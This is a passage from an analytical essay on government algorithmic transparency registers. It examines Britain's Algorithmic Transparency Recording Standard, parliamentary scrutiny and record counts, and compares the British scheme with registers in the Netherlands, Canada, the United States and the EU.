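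The Home Office might also have left nationality out of a register entry. When it released documents about its later tool for prioritising immigration cases, it blacked out one of the protected characteristics the tool used. A department that withholds such details in response to an information request is unlikely to volunteer them in a register.

### What the British standard requires

The government first published the standard in November 2021 as a voluntary scheme and made it compulsory for departments in February 2024. The *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) Mandatory Scope and Exemptions Policy* (2024), published that December, sets out the detailed rules. The requirement covers all government departments, and arm's-length bodies that provide public services or deal directly with the public. Arm's-length bodies are public organisations, such as regulators, that work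 at some distance from ministers. The standard is only recommended for the rest of the public sector, including local councils (Government Digital Service, *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard Hub*).

Police forces are also outside the compulsory scheme. By September 2024 they had submitted two records, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Response* to a freedom-of-information request. One was for a tool used by Hampshire and Thames Valley Police, and the other was for West Midlands Police's analysis of sexual convictions.

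A British department must publish a record of a tool if it significantly influences a decision that affects the public, or if the public uses it directly. The government's instructions, *Publish a record of algorithmic tools using the ATRS*, describe algorithmic tools as products that use "complex algorithms", including AI and statistical models. This wording could leave out important systems. Australia's Robodebt scheme harmed hundreds of thousands of people through a simple calculation, dividing a yearly income by 26. A British department could argue in good faith that a similar method did not need an entry.

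The register's timing also limits its use for scrutiny. Under the *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard guidance for public sector bodies*, a department should publish its record when it is piloting or using the tool. Parliament may therefore first learn of an algorithm when officials are already applying it to people, whereas a minister cannot sign an affirmative instrument until Parliament has seen the draft.

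Parliament has not put the standard into law. In a written answer republished on Parallel Parliament's *Government Departments* page (2026), the minister Ian Murray described it as a policy mandate that the government enforces through controls on digital spending. Before a team gets money for a tool covered by the standard, it must commit to publishing a record.

Tying spending approval to publication gives officials a strong reason to comply when they need money for a new project. The check is weaker for tools already in use. It requires only a commitment to publish, and it covers only digital spending above certain thresholds. If a department retrains a model or lowers a risk threshold within its existing budget, nobody in the spending process has a reason to ask whether the record is still accurate.

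### How many records?

The register grew slowly while it was voluntary. The Government Digital Service's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025) reported 59 records in May 2025, 53 of them added in the previous 12 months. The register therefore had only about six records in spring 2024, two and a half years after its launch. The Public Law Project's own register listed at least 55 automated systems in 2024.

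The Public Accounts Committee, a Commons committee that examines whether the government spends money well, counted 33 records in January 2025. Ministers then gave inconsistent figures. Feryal Clark told Parliament in July 2025 that the government had published more than 70, according to Parallel Parliament's *Public Sector* (2025). In November, Murray said there were over 36, in an answer that Parallel Parliament also carries. A few days later, HM Treasury's *Treasury Minutes Progress Report* (2025) gave the number as over 90.

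| Date | Records | Who gave the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Spring 2024 | About 6 | Calculated from the Government Digital Service's later total |
| January 2025 | 33 | Public Accounts Committee |
| May 2025 | 59 | Government Digital Service |
| July 2025 | Over 70 | Clark |
| November 2025 | Over 36 | Murray |
| December 2025 | Over 90 | HM Treasury |
| April 2026 | 125 | *Designing transparency for government AI* |
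| August 2026 | 136 | Tesseract Academy |

The last two figures come from *Designing transparency for government AI*, an article on the OECD's AI website, and Tesseract Academy's *The closest thing to a public register of government AI*, an outside research group's collection of all the records. Murray's number is true, since 90 is more than 36, but misleading. It is close to the total from the start of 2025, so an official may have copied it from an old briefing. Anyone could have corrected this harmless mistake by counting the entries online, but members have no such check when a minister misreports something inside a system.

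The larger uncertainty is how many records there ought to be. In January 2026 another member asked how many AI tools central government was using. Murray replied in February that departments were not required to report every tool to a central body. Without a total, the collection's 136 records could cover most of the tools that affect the public or a small fraction of them. The records come from 73 public bodies, fewer than two each on average, which suggests that many large organisations have not listed everything.

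### Did a parliamentary committee make a difference?

In March 2022, after an inquiry into technology in policing and the courts, the Lords Justice and Home Affairs Committee recommended a compulsory register of the algorithms used there. The government did not create one, and police were still exempt from the general standard more than two years later.

The Public Accounts Committee had more success. When it questioned senior officials on 30 January 2025, Sarah Munby, the top official in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, admitted there was "more to do on transparency", Computer Weekly reported. The committee's *Use of AI in Government* (2025), published in March, concluded that slow progress was putting public trust at risk. The committee asked the department to write to it within six months about how far other departments were complying with the standard and what it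 would do about the gaps.

The government agreed in June, in its formal replies to the committee (HM Treasury's *Treasury Minutes*, 2025), but gave itself until January 2026, ten months after the report instead of six. It also aimed to publish, by the end of 2025, a record for every tool that departments had identified by March of that year. This target excluded arm's-length bodies, although many of them deal directly with the public.

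The OECD article and Government Digital Service's *Working in the open* both report that the government met this target. The pace of publication suggests that the deadline helped. Departments added perhaps 35 records between December 2025 and April 2026, compared with about 30 in the previous seven months, and growth appears to have slowed again afterwards. The committee deserves only part of the credit, because the government had made the standard compulsory a year before the report and had announced in January 2025 that it would build on the scheme. But the government gave Parliament a date in its reply to the committee, and officials knew they would have to report on it.

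The committee has had less success finding out about compliance. The department wrote in November 2025 about the government's replies to the report (Public Accounts Committee, *Letter from the Permanent Secretary*, 2025). The Treasury's progress report the following month still listed the recommendation on the standard as unfinished.

The correspondence then moved to other subjects. Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Permanent Secretary* (2026), a summary of the department's letter of 18 May 2026, lists new dates or updates for recommendations on old computer systems, skills, purchasing and digital leadership, but not for the recommendation on the standard. The committee's chair wrote back in mid-June (Public Accounts Committee, *Letter from the Chair to the Permanent Secretary*, 2026). Munby's successor, Mian (2026), replied with plans for recruiting and training digital staff and did not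 mention the register.

The committee had asked about compliance, and the number of published records does not show how many tools are missing from the register. The department may nonetheless have considered the matter closed once it had published the records it promised. It must have had a list of identified tools to declare its target met. If it gave the committee an updated list each year, showing how many tools each department had and how many of those had records, members could see which departments were falling behind.

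The committee's questions, and those that Clark and Murray answered, were about the scheme as a whole. In these exchanges, no one cited a particular record and asked a minister to defend what the tool did. The government has instead studied the register's value to the public. In March 2026 the Government Digital Service finished evaluating whether the records increased people's understanding and trust. It describes the evaluation as an analysis of the published records. That method could find unclear entries, but measuring trust would require asking people who had read the records.

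### Assessing a system before anyone uses it

Mackenzie-Gray Scott and Edwards think that scrutiny has to begin earlier. Besides the lack of scrutiny in Parliament, they point out that designers or buyers of software often do not test it against the law, and that if someone later goes to court, judges may defer to the government without looking at the details of the system. They worry most about ignorance, because people who do not know that a system is harming them cannot challenge it.

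They mainly propose making public bodies assess a system's impact while designing it or before buying it. They also want algorithmic audits to become part of the duty of candour, which requires public bodies to disclose relevant facts to a court reviewing their decisions. This would help a judge in a case like JCWI's find out how a tool had worked.

They give practical reasons for assessing systems early. A program can make many decisions within minutes, so even a small share of unlawful ones puts the public at risk. The government may then have to pay for court cases, correct each decision and rebuild the system, which could cost more than automation had saved. They also quote the researcher Merve Hickok on a March 2020 contract in which the technology company Palantir agreed to help build the health service's Covid-19 data store for £1. The health service used a fast route for minor contracts,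 with no competing bids, and the public learned of the deal only after privacy activists asked questions. The contract's extension cost £23.5 million. A duty to assess every system before buying it would have caught the original contract, which was too small to trigger a check based on a spending threshold.

The proposal leaves open who would read the assessments. If an agency judges its own system and files the result, it may just justify a choice it has already made. Neither of the article's remedies gives Parliament a vote, although the article objects that software bypasses the scrutiny that laws receive. Still, an assessment would have required the Home Office to explain, before using the visa tool, why it needed nationality and how it would detect a feedback loop. Instead, the Home Office promised an assessment after it had been sued.

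Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, proposed a similar idea to Parliament in the Public Authority Algorithmic and Automated Decision-Making Systems Bill of 2024. The bill would have required public bodies to publish an impact assessment before using a system and to keep a public record of it. It would also have given people a way to contest decisions and restricted the purchase of systems that suppliers would not open to scrutiny. As a private member's bill, it was unlikely to pass without the government's support. Ministers thought that the existing standard and their planned data reforms were enough, and the bill did not become law.

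The previous government had explained its reluctance more fully in 2023, in another answer on Parallel Parliament. It thought that putting the standard into law so early might make the standard harder to adapt as technology changed, and it promised to reconsider when the standard had matured. It also admitted that it had no comprehensive view of the automated tools public bodies used.

The concern about flexibility has some basis, because the government revised the standard in May 2025. If an Act had listed every field of the form, officials would have needed Parliament to change it. But an Act could contain only the duty to publish and let ministers set the fields by instrument, which members could read and vote on. The argument that the standard is too new has weakened, since it has been compulsory for almost three years. The planned data reforms are not a substitute for the standard, because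 ministers can decide by regulation which cases have meaningful human involvement. An official who makes the final decision on a visa is meaningfully involved, so the 2025 Act's safeguards would probably not reach a tool that only sorts applications.

### Registers in other countries

The Netherlands, Canada, the United States and the European Union differ in what they list and when. The table compares their formal rules.

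| | Would a simple fixed rule count? | When must the entry appear? | What happens if the system changes? | Penalty for a missing entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British standard | Doubtful | At the pilot or launch | The department should revise the record | Possible loss of new digital funding |
| Dutch algorithm register | Yes | No legal deadline | The agency decides | None |
| Canadian impact assessments | Yes | Before launch | The department must update the assessment if the system's function or scope changes | None specific to the directive |
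| US federal AI inventories | Usually not | In a yearly list, which includes planned uses | The next yearly list should show it | None specific to the inventory |
| EU database of high-risk AI | No | Before use | The entry must stay up to date | A public body may not use an unregistered system |

The first column matters for the Australian cases. Robodebt and the Targeted Compliance Framework applied fixed rules, and the aged-care department insisted that its tool was not AI. A list limited to AI could leave out all three.

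#### The Netherlands

The Dutch government opened its national register in December 2022, after the childcare benefits scandal led members of parliament to call for one. Ministries, municipalities and other public bodies can use it to describe any algorithm, including simple ones. Registration was not legally required at the start, but the government has planned to make it so. Ministries promised to enter at least their high-risk algorithms by the end of 2025.

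In October 2024 the Dutch Court of Audit, which checks government spending and reports to parliament, published a survey of 70 central government organisations. They reported 433 AI systems, of which only about 5%, or roughly 20, were in the public register. The organisations had not assessed the risks of more than half of the 433 systems.

Some of the 433 systems were experiments or office tools, such as software that summarises documents, and a register need not list all of those. The survey also relied on what organisations reported, so it could have missed some systems. Even so, it gave the Dutch parliament a count of systems to compare with the number of register entries, which the British committee lacks. The benefits office never had to register its risk model, which it had stopped using before the register opened. If it had registered the model in 2014 with an honest list of indicators,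 members could have challenged the use of nationality six years before the regulator's report.

#### Canada

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which took effect in 2019, applies to federal systems that make or support administrative decisions, whether they use fixed rules or trained models. Before launching a system, a department must complete a questionnaire that sets the system's impact level and publish the result on the government's open-data website. Systems at higher levels need more outside review, and a human must make the final decision.

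One of the published assessments concerns software similar to the British visa tool. In 2018 Canada's immigration department began testing a system that sorted visitor visa applications from China and India, and it later extended the system to other countries. According to the department's assessment, the software identifies routine applications, whose eligibility it can approve, and sends the rest to officers. It does not refuse applications or recommend refusal. Members of the Canadian parliament can therefore read how the tool divides the work. The effect on other applicants is less clear, because officers may look harder at applications that the software did not classify as routine.

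The department published no such assessment for Chinook, a spreadsheet-based tool that lets officers view and process many applications at once. It held that the directive did not apply because Chinook neither made nor recommended decisions. Immigration lawyers learned about the tool largely through evidence in court cases, and a House of Commons committee later heard concerns about it. The same problem exists in Finland and Britain, where the department that runs a tool also decides whether the rules cover it.

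Canadian federal departments have been slow to publish assessments of their automated tools. In 2024 a project led by Joanna Redden at Western University listed 303 automated tools in use by Canadian public bodies, while the federal government had published fewer than 30 assessments. This comparison exaggerates the gap because Redden's list includes provinces, cities and police forces, which the federal directive does not bind. In November 2025 the government added a separate AI register covering more than 400 systems in 42 federal institutions. A House of Commons committee had recommended a public register of algorithmic tools three years earlier, in a report on facial recognition.

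Entries in the new register are much shorter than the assessments. A member can learn from the register that a system exists, then look for an assessment to see how it affects decisions. If there is none, the member can put a specific question to the minister.

#### The United States

An executive order of December 2020 required American agencies to publish yearly inventories of their AI, and Congress put the requirement into statute two years later. The inventories leave out national-security systems but cover planned uses as well as current ones, so members of Congress can sometimes learn of a tool before an agency uses it.

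Christie Lawrence, Isaac Cui and Daniel Ho of Stanford University found in 2022 that about half of the agencies they studied had not published an inventory. The Government Accountability Office then audited the inventories' contents and reported in December 2023 that 20 of 23 large agencies had listed about 1,200 current and planned uses. Five of the 20 had given complete information on each use, and the other 15 had left out required details or entered wrong ones. The auditors made 35 recommendations to 19 agencies.

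A separate audit two months later found that one of the two cybersecurity uses the Department of Homeland Security had listed was not AI. An inventory can therefore include systems that do not belong as well as omit ones that do.

These audits are the best documented use of any register by a legislature, because the auditors work for Congress and follow up their recommendations. But they check whether agencies filled in the inventory properly, and an accurate entry can contain little detail. For the invented benefits agency, an entry stating that a model "prioritises claims for review" would be correct whether the threshold was 0.8 or 0.6. A member could not tell from it that 9,000 more people a year were now facing checks.

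The White House budget office has also told agencies to stop using "high-impact" AI that does not meet minimum safeguards, such as testing before use and a way to appeal. Britain's scheme has no penalty this strong. However, each agency decides whether its own systems are high-impact, and the president's staff can change the rules without Congress.

#### The European Union

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 creates a database of high-risk systems, including those that assess whether people qualify for public benefits. Companies that sell these systems must register them. A public body that uses one must add its own entry, with a summary of its assessment of how the system affects people's rights. It may not use a system that it finds is missing from the database. No other scheme in the table makes registration a condition of use.

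The database has two large gaps for the kinds of system that legislatures have struggled with. The Act does not treat a program as AI if it only carries out rules that people wrote, so income averaging would fall outside the Act. Authorities register their systems for policing, migration and border control in a closed section that only the European Commission and national regulators can read. A European visa tool that sorted people by risk would have an entry, but neither the public nor an ordinary member of parliament could see it.

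The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them because the technical standards were not ready. For the group that includes benefits and migration systems, the new date would be December 2027 at the latest. Even on the original timetable, the database would have been in full use for only four months, too short a time to judge how well agencies fill it in.

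### What researchers found in the entries

The first studies of registers concerned Amsterdam and Helsinki, which launched theirs in September 2020 with a handful of systems each. The philosopher Luciano Floridi welcomed them as a promising way to inform the public. Corinne Cath and Fieke Jansen replied in *Dutch Comfort* (2021) that the registers left out the most contested uses, such as policing and the control of welfare fraud. They argued that a city could gain a reputation for openness by describing its harmless tools. Their criticism also applies to legislatures, because members who assume a register is complete may stop looking for what is missing.

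National schemes have partly met this objection by requiring certain kinds of tool to be listed, but their exemptions tend to cover the same fields that Cath and Jansen identified. Britain does not require records from the police, and the EU keeps police entries out of public view. In 2022, Marion Oswald and colleagues interviewed people in and around British policing about the transparency standard. They found general support for openness, along with worries about extra work, unclear definitions and revealing methods to criminals.

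A department could address the last of these worries by publishing a general description and sending a committee a confidential, full version with the inputs, thresholds and results for different groups. Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee already reads secret material about the intelligence agencies, so members can handle such documents under strict rules. For the visa tool, a confidential entry with the list of nationalities and the refusal rate for each would have let a committee spot the feedback loop without showing applicants how to avoid a red rating.
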